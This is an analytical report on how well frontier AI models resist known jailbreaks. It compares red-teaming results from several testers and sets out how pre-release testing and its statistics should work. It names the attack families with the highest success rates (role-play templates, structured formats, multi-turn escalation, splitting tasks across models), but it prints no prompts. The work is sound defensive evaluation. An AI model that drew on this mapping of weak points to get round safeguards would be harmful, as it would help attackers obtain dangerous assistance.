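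The $14,200 figure is a bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay far less. It also reflects how long the team searched more than how strong each model is. The same figure appears for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the team also found nothing.

FAR.AI's main claim is that the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold. This compares a simple average for Grok 4.5 with a lower bound calculated differently. If both figures are taken from Appendix B, the two strongest models cost at least 70 to 140 times as much to break as Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, so the claim is roughly right. The ranking of the models also stayed the same whenever the team varied its assumptions about the attacker and the thresholds, though the dollar figures changed.

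These figures include only what the model's provider charges for queries by an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are not market prices.

### Rerunning an old catalogue

Timm and colleagues turned public ideas into new prompts. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme, instead runs its whole catalogue of existing jailbreaks against each new model, which is closer to what many users do on launch day. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on its successor Opus 4.8, and 11 on Fable 5.

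The last figure, 11, is the least certain. It is a minimum because 0DIN was still testing when Anthropic shut off access to Fable 5 on June 12, and Hall doesn't say how much of the catalogue 0DIN had tested by then. The post also doesn't give the catalogue's size, so the 130 jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.7 could be most of it or a small fraction. If 0DIN added new jailbreaks between runs, the share that worked fell more steeply than the number did.

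The post also doesn't give the domain or severity of what the jailbreaks obtained, so a jailbreak that produces insults may count as much as one that produces malware. Another gap applies only to Fable 5. When a classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the post doesn't say whether any of the 11 successes came from Opus 4.8.

0DIN has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a scanner that tests models against known attacks. The post advertises the scanner and calls such tests essential. But a scanner is easier to sell when many old jailbreaks still work, so 0DIN had no obvious motive to exaggerate the fall from 130 to 11. Hall attributes the export controls on Fable 5 to Pliny the Liberator's posts, although the report that alarmed the government came from Amazon researchers. The fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

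0DIN found 91 jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.8, while Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in any of their five domains. These results are compatible because 0DIN may count a jailbreak that unlocks a single behaviour of any kind, whereas FAR.AI counted only methods that worked on most requests about weapons or cyberattacks. A model can therefore remain vulnerable to dozens of old jailbreaks even if none of them reliably elicits the most dangerous help.

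### The Resilience Gap

Some models answer harmful requests without a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues sent Grok 4.5 their 180 technical requests ten times each without a jailbreak, and it gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of them. Testers who don't account for this can credit a jailbreak with answers the model would have given anyway.

MLCommons deals with the problem through a measure called the Resilience Gap, which it introduced in its *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* (2025). It expresses the consortium's comparison of plain and reworked requests as a single number:

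Resilience Gap = share of safe answers without an attack − share of safe answers under attack

A system that answers safely 90% of the time without an attack and 70% of the time under attack has a gap of 20 percentage points. A negative gap means the system answered safely more often under attack.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 264 requests. There were 24 requests in each of 11 categories, ranging from violent crime and indiscriminate weapons to hate and defamation. The results cover 11 single-message attacks from research papers, practitioners and online communities. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one.

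The 11.08% is a poor estimate of how often these systems answer harmful requests in general, because the testers picked requests that at least 2 of 12 systems had answered unsafely in a trial run and, among those, preferred ones that most systems had answered safely.

The attacks increased unsafe answers most on subjects where systems were best at refusing plain requests. Unsafe answers about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, and those about indiscriminate weapons from 3.65% to 17.85%. Unsafe answers about sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. The figures without an attack are based on only 192 answers per category (24 requests to each of eight systems), so the 1.56% for violent crime represents three answers.

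Some families of old jailbreaks worked much better than others. Almost four years after DAN appeared, role-play and template attacks, the family it belongs to, obtained unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, the highest rate of any family. Attacks that wrap the request in a structured format succeeded 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks, direct orders to ignore the rules, and small alterations to the text each succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time.

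For some attacks, the testers couldn't reproduce the success rates in the original papers. Newer models may be more resistant, but the papers also differ in what they count as success. Some count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal, which makes an attack look much stronger than it would in a test that requires useful harmful content.

### Why some systems did better under attack

Three of the eight systems (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) had negative gaps. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* offers several possible explanations, but its data can't distinguish between them.

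A system may give a harmless answer only because it fails to understand a request that an attacker has encoded or reworded. Such a system could become more vulnerable as it becomes more capable. A system may instead recognise the typical form of a jailbreak and refuse whatever the prompt contains. This is a real defence, but the system might also refuse harmless prompts that have the same form. A jailbreak may also appear to fail because the automated judge misses harmful content in an answer that is itself encoded or oddly formatted.

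Public jailbreaks can still work on a system with a negative Resilience Gap. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that a jailbreak posted on social media for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and succeeded on every harmful request they tried. The gap is an average over many attacks, most of which may fail, but an attacker can keep using the one that works.

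The judge's mistakes also make the percentages hard to interpret. Against human labels, it passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. The second rate can't apply to the whole benchmark, because at least 37.9% of answers would then count as unsafe however well the systems behaved, and only 18.65% did under attack. The human-labelled answers were probably harder to judge than most, so readers can't use these error rates to correct the published percentages. MLCommons also warns against treating the percentages as precise.

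### Differences between developers

Which company made a model seems to matter more than anything else in these results. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did best in FAR.AI's test, and Cisco found a similar pattern in a separate test. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) gives the results for 15 closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service or a partner's. When attackers could continue over several messages, they succeeded 11% to 16% of the time against Claude models, nearly 25% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 73% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 88% against Grok 4.1 Fast. Most of the attacks were familiar types, such as role-play and gradual escalation.

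Cisco sells AI security products, so it too benefits from alarming results, but that gives it no clear reason to favour one developer over another. Results can also depend heavily on settings. In Cisco's test, turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut the success rate by more than 40 percentage points.

Cisco's results suggest that tests using only single messages, such as the MLCommons benchmark, can miss weaknesses that appear in longer conversations. Only a few percent of single-message attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded, but the success rate was about nine times as high when attackers could persist. Single-message attacks worked comparatively well on Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, yet in longer conversations it had the lowest rate of all the models, about 8%. A developer that replays old jailbreaks one message at a time could therefore misjudge which model is safer.

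Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic deployed its classifiers in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed its own layered safeguards that July. This explanation is plausible, but the study compared finished products and couldn't isolate the effect of any one layer. In a December 2025 talk, Davies also attributed safety gains to engineering investment. Over about six months, the time testers needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

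A company's newer model isn't always harder to jailbreak than its older one. FAR.AI's expert combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, they included about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5.

Several developers have released new models since FAR.AI's July test. The security company Gray Swan has tested some of them with jailbreaks that come from its public competitions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes two benchmarks, each covering 54 models, that give the chance that one attempt obtains help with chemical or biological weapons. For three models that it added in November 2026, the rates are:

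| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

OpenAI's models again did better than Google's. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so these rates don't measure how often a fixed set of published jailbreaks works. They also aren't comparable with FAR.AI's counts, because they describe single attempts and attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 2.9% success rate would have an even chance of at least one success after about 24 tries, though one success is far short of a universal jailbreak.

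In the competitions, ordinary persistence worked less well on some models than on others. In a contest that ended on November 27, 2026, participants made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models and succeeded 2.8% of the time. The rate was 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. About a quarter of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once.

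### Differences between domains

Old jailbreak techniques work least well where developers have concentrated their defences, most clearly in biology. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in four of its domains, but none in biology.

Filters outside the model may explain much of this. Timm and colleagues recorded how often each company's system blocked a plain request before the model generated anything. In biology, Google's system blocked at least 97% of requests and SpaceXAI's more than 80%. In cyber and explosives, neither blocked any. Other defences can also work. OpenAI's system blocked at most 20% of plain requests about chemical, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats at that stage, yet the team found no universal jailbreak for Sol in those domains.

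The result for biology is also less certain than the others. The automated judge missed a third of real biology jailbreaks, its highest miss rate in any domain. If those misses were spread evenly across attacks, even an attack that worked every time would have scored only 67%, below the threshold for a universal jailbreak. They can't have been spread quite that evenly, because the team found universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, but some universal jailbreaks may have gone uncounted for the newer models.

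### Does a larger model resist better?

Larger systems had a smaller average Resilience Gap in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, but this is only weak evidence that size itself protects a model. The three systems with up to 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) averaged about 21 points. The average across all eight systems was 7.57, which implies that the five larger ones averaged close to zero.

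That looks like a large effect, but three systems are very few, and they differ from the rest in more than size. One of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, dates from 2024. The testers also used it to generate one of the attacks and to choose the settings for others, so its gap may be too high. Gemma 4 31B, which had a negative gap, counts as large although it is right at the boundary. Small systems may also understand some disguised requests less well, which would make them look safer on those attacks than they are.

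Davies found that scores on capability tests accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well leading models resisted jailbreaks. Whether a model's weights were open made a bigger difference, with open-weight models about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model can't make everyone who downloads it run the classifiers and monitoring that protect a hosted model.

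## What should testing before a release cover?

Developers can learn which old jailbreaks work on a new model only by trying them, and they can't try all of them in every form. Suppose a developer wants to cover 16 kinds of harm, 30 known techniques, 7 languages, 5 ways of reaching the model, and both single messages and longer conversations. These choices give 33,600 combinations. With ten harmful requests for each, the test needs 336,000 attempts, and combining techniques would add more.

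Software testers often handle this problem with pairwise testing. They choose a sample in which every pair of choices occurs at least once, so that each technique is tried with each kind of harm, each language with each entry point, and so on. In this example, 480 combinations are enough (30 techniques × 16 harms, with the other choices spread among them). Ten requests for each combination make 4,800 attempts, which would cost $480 at ten cents each, although long agent tasks cost far more. The sample can miss a weakness that appears only when three particular choices are combined, so testers should try more variations of any attack that succeeds.

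The plan below lists what such a test should vary.

| What varies | What to include | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Everything the product's rules forbid, with extra requests in the gravest domains | A model gets worse in an area nobody checked |
| Technique | Examples from every known family, such as role-play, encodings, structured formats and gradual escalation | The test covers only the jailbreaks that were recently in the news |
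| Wording | The published prompt, new prompts built on the same idea, and combinations | A patched prompt looks like a fixed weakness |
| Way in | Chat, system instructions, files and images, tools, long agent tasks | A jailbreak that fails in chat works for business customers |
| Language | Widely spoken languages and some with less training data | Safeguards work mainly in English |
| Length | Single messages, conversations, tasks with hundreds of steps | Persistent attackers do much better than the test predicts |
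| Target | The complete system, then each layer separately | The test measures something no attacker will face, or one layer hides a fault in another |

### Deciding what counts as a failure

Testers need written rules on what the system should refuse, because the same answer can count as a jailbreak under one policy and be allowed under another. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a list of the cyber harms it had designed the classifiers to block and those it had not.

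The rules have since changed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, any user may use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but not in compiled programs, where the skill is more useful to attackers. The Amazon researchers had mostly got Fable 5 to find flaws in source code, so anyone who reran their method on Fable 5.1 would have to count many of the same answers as acceptable.

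Testers also have to use tasks that the model could complete if nothing stopped it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes cyber tasks, including exploiting vulnerabilities and developing ransomware, that the weaker models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually finish. If an attacker failed to get Fable 5 to do one of them, the likely reason was a refusal or a block. With harder tasks, testers could have mistaken a lack of ability for a strong safeguard.

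### Old techniques in new words

Testers should include the published prompts, because they are easy to rerun and many users will copy them on launch day. But if a developer trained its safeguards on those same prompts, a pass shows only that the safeguards recognise the text. Anthropic made the training data for its cyber classifiers resemble the jailbreaks that most concerned it, then repeatedly added attacks from its automated red-teamers. Writing new prompts that use a known technique tests whether such a defence works beyond its training examples. A developer can make this test stricter by keeping some known techniques out of training and using them only in tests.

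Combinations of jailbreak techniques need their own tests because safeguards that stop two techniques separately may not stop them together. FAR.AI's hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all came from combining mostly public building blocks. Thirty techniques make 435 pairs, which is a lot for experts to write by hand but easy for software to sample.

Testing should also cover techniques that failed on the previous model, since a new model can be weaker against them. Anthropic's reviewers found the model behind Fable 5.1 somewhat easier to sway than its predecessor when a harmful request was presented as an academic or historical exercise, one of the oldest ideas in jailbreaking. OpenAI had a similar setback in November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's statement that it adjusted which high-risk requests both models refuse "after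 observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Thezvi thinks the change solved only part of the problem.

### Ways into the system

In a chat app, the developer's instructions, known as the system prompt, influence every answer. Companies that build products on the model through its programming interface, or API, write their own system prompt or use none. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 plain harmful requests without the additional production safeguards. The share of harmful answers was 0.47% with a near-final version of the system prompt for Claude's own chat app and 5.33% through the API without a system prompt. A developer that tries known jailbreaks only in its own app could therefore miss many that work elsewhere.

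An attacker with API access can also write the system prompt, so tests should include hostile system prompts. Testers should try files and images separately, because a filter that works well on typed text may work less well when the same request is in an image. Several of FAR.AI's building blocks converted text into another medium.

Testers should distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim of a prompt injection, where the developer has to check whether the agent follows a stranger's instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and both of Anthropic's cards report prompt injection separately.

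Agents that use tools over many steps are the hardest to test and probably the most important for cyberattacks. Anthropic weighted its classifiers' training data towards long agent tasks because such tasks make widespread abuse possible. On one benchmark of software exploitation, in which nobody tried to get past the safeguards, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. A test that stopped after ten turns could have missed many of those blocks and wouldn't have shown how much useful work the model did before them.

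### Languages and longer conversations

Anthropic's standard test of plain harmful requests covers 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. All seven have hundreds of millions of speakers or a large amount of text online, so good results in them are weak evidence of how a model will behave in languages where it has had less safety training. A developer could test a small sample of known jailbreaks in a few such languages and expand the sample if the results are worse.

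To test longer conversations, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and a Claude model plays that user. The test is adaptive because the simulated user responds to what the tested model writes, and it can catch failures that no single message reveals. Reviewers of Fable 5.1 noticed that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

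The attack methods in these conversations have to change as attackers' methods do. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated the conversations about tracking and surveillance to reflect new threats. For Fable 5.1, it replaced its test on influence operations with 16 broader scenarios, with ten conversations each, and began counting partial help as a failure. Such updates keep a test relevant but make its results harder to compare with earlier ones, so developers should also keep a fixed set of old attacks.

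### Testing the system that customers will use

The release decision should be based on tests of the final version with its classifiers on, because attackers will face the complete system. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, had developed a jailbreak against an earlier version and needed five days of work to adapt it to the launch version.

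Testing only the complete system can hide a fault in one layer. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's model with full safeguards, with the biological classifiers off, and with neither the classifiers nor the model's own biological safeguards. With only the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them. The complete system refused every time, so testing it alone would have missed the fault. After SecureBio reported the fault, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

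This matters for known jailbreaks because, if the model itself no longer refuses, a jailbreak only has to get past the classifier. OpenAI was able to correct the fault because SecureBio started testing early enough. SecureBio got access on October 26, reported its first findings on October 30, and received an updated version on November 6. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

Fable 5 makes it harder to define the complete system, because a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers when a classifier blocks a cyber request. Testers therefore have to record which model gave each answer. A blocked attacker might still get harmful help from Opus 4.8. In one of Anthropic's tests, described below, an automated attacker got it to complete 57% of a set of short cyber tasks. Anthropic argues that this adds no danger, because anyone could already use Opus 4.8 directly. That is a reasonable way to judge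 the extra risk of releasing Fable 5, but the test results should still include Opus 4.8's answers.

Test results also go out of date. Anthropic says system prompts and classifier settings differ between products and change on a different schedule from the models. It calls its broad test results for Fable 5 a snapshot from early June 2026. A developer should rerun its known jailbreaks when it changes a classifier, even if the model stays the same.

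### The tests of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's tests of Fable 5's cyber safeguards before the June 9 launch are among the most fully described for any model. Their methods varied widely, and several tests attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards instead of Fable 5.

| Tester | What was attacked | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed outside partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | Single harmful requests, plain and with 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers |
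| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two narrow jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | Completed 5% of tasks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | Experts with manual and automated methods, for a few hours and then about two days | Answers to single cyber questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
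| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Custom software and repeated attempts, over several days | One browser exploit and some simpler tasks, nothing universal |

The test with 30 public jailbreaks comes closest to checking the techniques attackers can look up. The partner asked for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests, with or without a jailbreak. But the partner sent only single messages, and Anthropic doesn't name the 30 techniques or say how many requests the partner made. The result doesn't contradict 0DIN's report that at least 11 catalogued jailbreaks still worked on Fable 5, because 0DIN's catalogue wasn't limited to cyberattacks.

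Another firm, 10a Labs, tried established techniques on a longer task, spending about 20 hours trying to get a model to write ransomware, and failed. It reported that the classifiers responded to risky keywords and also to the overall pattern of an operation once enough of its parts had appeared.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), mentions an external bounty that produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. The system card shows that those hours were from the public competition on Opus 4.8, not from attacks on Fable 5, as a reader would naturally assume. The classifier was the same for both models, but the detector that screens traffic first was a separate version trained for Opus 4.8.

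The hours are also Anthropic's estimate, based on the number of attempts. About 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours would be one every 36 seconds, so many were probably quick tries. Participants could write the system prompt and use extra tools, including other AI models, as long as the tested model did the essential thinking. But they had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks heavily, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The private competition did use Fable 5, but it was short and Anthropic required participants to verify themselves, so it drew only 2,000 submissions.

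Anthropic's automated attacker didn't have these limits. It was a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the usual refusals. In each run, it tried to get the target model to complete a short cyber task. It had up to 400 turns with the target, and could split the task into smaller parts and rewind or restart after a block. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 as the target, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

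The fall to 5% is the best evidence that the new safeguards made a difference, because all three models were tested against the same attacker. The result may still make Fable 5 look safer than it is. Anthropic developed the attacker as part of its work on the classifiers, and the classifiers' training data included attacks from automated red-teamers. If this attacker produced some of those attacks, the classifiers had already been trained on its methods. Anthropic considers the remaining 5% unimportant because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

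The UK institute's result is the most worrying in the table. Within a few hours, its experts had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about subjects such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to agent tasks, where it sometimes enabled several harmful steps. When Fable 5 launched, they could not yet reliably get the model through a complete long task, but they were still working on it.

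Anthropic describes this as progress towards a universal jailbreak, which its announcement defines as a method that lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. A method that works only on single questions does not meet that definition. The institute's first jailbreak might already have qualified under FAR.AI's 75% threshold, but the institute gave no success rate. It also warned that the time it had needed does not show how Fable 5 compares with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks during a short test.

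The institute's experts found weaknesses within hours that tests with 30 public jailbreaks had not revealed. A list of known techniques therefore can't replace people who adapt their attacks, but it is still useful for finding old weaknesses quickly.

Measured against the coverage plan, the Fable 5 tests were strong on agent tasks and variety of attackers. Anthropic's account of them describes only tests of cyber safeguards and doesn't mention images or languages. Fable 5 also had new biology classifiers, which sent most biology requests to Opus 4.8, but neither the announcement nor the card's list of contents includes similar jailbreak tests for them. Anthropic's separate biology bounty may have provided some evidence.

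### What system cards disclose about known jailbreaks

The card for Fable 5.1 gives more detail than the previous card about some attacks but less about public ones. It doesn't report replaying a numbered set of public jailbreaks. The closest equivalent is a test by Gray Swan, whose automated attacker had learned from techniques that people used in its competitions. The attacker tried to get useful answers to 100 harmful requests and 100 that could serve good or bad purposes. It succeeded on two, both from the second group.

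Anthropic also improved its own automated test. It added seven tasks, removed two that no longer ran, and ran the test eight times per model to reduce the effect of chance. An automated system checked whether the attacker had reached its goal. Anthropic reran Fable 5 on the revised tasks to make the comparison fair, and Fable 5.1 was about as resistant.

According to the card, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing, sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible jailbreaks. Anthropic judged that one was permitted work and that the other ten were made up of individually acceptable requests, such as asking for a fix for a flaw or an explanation of how a type of flaw works. In four of those ten sessions the testers produced a working exploit, but a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well without Fable 5.1.

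That may be right, but the card doesn't report a test of it. In principle, a simple test would give the weaker model the same tasks and the same amount of human help, but no material from Fable 5.1. If the weaker model did equally well, the sessions would provide little evidence about Fable 5.1's safeguards. If it did much worse, splitting a task between models would count as a known technique that the safeguards hadn't stopped.

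Readers also have to check which safeguards were on. For the June card, Anthropic ran its broad test of plain harmful requests on Fable 5 with the classifiers active, and 96.94% of answers through the API were harmless. In September it ran the test on Fable 5.1 without the additional production safeguards and got 94.67%. The September card prints both figures in one table despite the different set-ups. A fairer comparison is with Mythos 5, which scored 97.09% without those safeguards, so the model itself seems to have got somewhat worse.

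OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has separate sections for static jailbreak tests and for tests over several messages, which is useful because a model that resists a fixed list of jailbreaks can still fail under repeated attempts. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an unusual kind of jailbreak that tries to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which a competitor could use to train a model without the same safeguards. In an adaptive test, automated attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. These figures cover only this kind of attack, so they are consistent with OpenAI's admission that GPT-6.2 had become less resistant to jailbreaks in other respects.

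Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2, released in November, are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing the classifiers blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests and 40% fewer biology requests than before. Both claims can be true if the new classifiers are better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. But a developer that loosens a filter this much should rerun every jailbreak the old filter stopped, including those that disguise a harmful request as harmless.

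A system card could include much more information about tests of known jailbreaks without helping attackers. It could give the date of the list used, the number of techniques from each family, the share that testers had rewritten or combined, and the safeguards that were on during testing, none of which would reveal a prompt.

### Five hours for biology, ten minutes for other harms

A single success rate for a whole model can hide large differences between kinds of harm. Davies's team needed five hours to break one model's biological safeguards, which covered a narrow category of harm, but only ten minutes to break its safeguards against other harms. Davies calls attack time a rough measure, and it depends on who is attacking and what they already know.

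Davies's talk also shows why testing before a release should include known jailbreaks. In a separate comparison of two models released six months apart, the team broke the older one's safeguards in minutes because they used a public attack they already knew. Anybody who had tried public attacks on that model might have found its weakness just as quickly.

Anthropic's results suggest that the extra protection in the most serious domains comes largely from safeguards around the model. Without them, the model behind Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor in longer conversations about biological weapons, surveillance and violent extremism. The additional production safeguards helped offset this decline. Where a domain has no dedicated classifier, safety depends more on the model's training and instructions. For example, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout 60% of conversations about suicide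 and self-harm through the API, and 94% with the chat app's instructions.

Such percentages can't be used to rank the domains, because Anthropic grades each kind of harm by its own rules, some stricter than others. Anthropic also warns against comparing scores between categories. To find where its defences are weakest, a developer could give the same testers the same techniques and the same amount of time in each domain.

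### Everything known, or the gravest harms first?

Developers can't test everything thoroughly, so they have to choose what to prioritize. One view is that they should concentrate on the few domains in which a jailbreak could help somebody do catastrophic harm. Skilled testers are scarce, and the Fable 5 tests suggest that they need days to find serious weaknesses in a well-defended domain. If they spend a day trying to make a model be rude, they have one less day to test its safeguards against helping with bioweapons.

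This view also implies that a weaker model needs less testing, because even a universal jailbreak of it would give an attacker less. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 lighter cyber safeguards than Fable 5 because it judged Sonnet 5 much less capable of cyberattacks.

The opposing view is that developers should try every known jailbreak against everything the product forbids. Users won't limit themselves to the most serious dangers when the product launches, and less serious harms can affect far more people. Broad tests also find problems that nobody was looking for. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to plain requests more often than Opus 5 did, a difference that a test limited to cyberattacks and biology would have missed. Most of the difference came from questions about illegal drugs, and smaller parts came from questions about eating disorders and targeted violence.

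The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the tests they call for use different resources. Software can replay thousands of known prompts with little human effort, while adaptive attacks take a lot of experts' time. A developer can therefore run the broad test of known prompts early, when there is still time to retrain the model, and save most of the experts' time for the gravest harms. Experts should also investigate any sudden failure in the broad test, because a technique that has started to work on questions about drugs may need only a little adaptation to work on more dangerous requests.

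It is harder to decide whose rules a test should follow. A general benchmark may penalise a security product for finding vulnerabilities, which is its purpose, or pass a children's tutor that gives answers suitable only for adults. The product's own rules are more relevant to its users, but a developer that writes the rules can change them to permit what would otherwise be failures, and outsiders may not be able to tell a sensible change from a convenient one. A test based only on the product's rules can also miss a successful attack. In the four Trajectory Labs sessions that ended in an exploit, every request to Fable 5.1 was acceptable under Anthropic's policy. Testers should therefore report both whether the system broke its own rules and whether the attacker got what they wanted.

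## What does a clean result on known jailbreaks prove?

When a developer tries a set of known jailbreaks on a new model and none works, the test shows that those attacks failed on that version of the system, as far as the grader could tell. Developers usually want to draw a broader conclusion, such as that hardly any public jailbreak works. Whether the test supports one depends on how the testers chose the attacks, how many they tried, how often the grader was wrong, and what an attacker might do that the testers didn't.

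### How many working jailbreaks can a clean test miss?

Suppose that a share p of all the attacks in some collection works on a model, and testers draw n of them at random. Each attack fails with probability 1 − p, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out is the one for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so:

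95% upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

FAR.AI used the rule of three to put a minimum on the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It tested 1,000 random combinations of mostly public techniques, and none was universal for either model. With 95% confidence, the share of combinations that are universal is therefore at most about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so the test can't distinguish a model with no universal jailbreaks in that collection from a model with 300,000.

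The bound also depends on random sampling. Timm and colleagues sampled evenly from the 23 building blocks that carry the harmful request and picked everything else at random. The 0.3% is a fair bound on the average across those 23, but each appeared in only about 43 combinations, so the bound for any single one is nearly 7%. A model could be weak to one kind of role-play, for example, and still complete the test without a failure.

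The formula doesn't apply to the 500 combinations that FAR.AI's expert put together, because the expert deliberately favoured blocks that tend to work. Those 500 failures are probably still the stronger evidence, because the expert's combinations were about 12 times as likely to be universal as random ones on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But nobody can turn that into a percentage for Fable 5 or Sol.

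In this calculation, n is the number of jailbreaks tested, not the number of attempts. If testers send 1,000 harmful requests through each of 30 jailbreaks, they have made 30,000 attempts but sampled only 30 jailbreaks. The bound on the share of similar jailbreaks that work is then 9.5%, and sending more requests through the same 30 doesn't lower it.

A bound also covers only the kind of success the testers were looking for. FAR.AI was looking for universal jailbreaks, so it dropped any combination that worked on only three of the first eight requests in a domain. A model could give quite a few harmful answers in such a test and still get a clean result.

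### Attackers who keep trying

An attacker who makes k independent attempts, each with probability p of working, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 1% chance per attempt becomes a 63% chance over 100 attempts. The table combines this formula with the bound above to show how likely an attacker with 100 attempts could still be to succeed after a clean test.

| Clean attempts in the test | Highest success rate the test can't rule out | Attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
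|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% |

If a developer wants 95% confidence that an attacker has at most a 10% chance of success, it needs about 28 test attempts, all of which fail, for every attempt the attacker will make. This is feasible if the attacker types prompts by hand, but it gets expensive if the attacker uses software that can make thousands of attempts.

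Real attempts aren't fully independent, and this can change the answer a lot. An average success rate of 1% could mean that every request has a 1% chance on every try, in which case repeating a failed request helps. It could also mean that one request in 100 always works and the other 99 never do, in which case repeating a failed request doesn't help. Attackers have at least some randomness to exploit. When Timm and colleagues sent plain harmful requests ten times each, a company's filters could block a request on one run and let the same request through on another. Testers can measure how much persistence helps by repeating each attempt and reporting both the share of attempts that succeed and the number of requests that succeed at least once.

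The formula also covers only one success, and many attacks need several. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, a ten-step task would take about 1,000 attempts on average, which gives the developer many more chances to detect the attack through monitoring. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection because the attacker can reuse it at each step instead of searching again.

### What the grader misses

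FAR.AI's automated grader counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. The misses are the bigger problem for a clean result because they can hide jailbreaks that worked.

An attack that works on 75% of requests must succeed on at least 4 of 8 to pass FAR.AI's first filter. If the trials are independent and the grading is perfect, it passes about 97% of the time. But if the grader detects only 76.4% of successes, it records a success on about 57% of requests (0.75 × 0.764), and the attack's chance of passing falls to about 78%.

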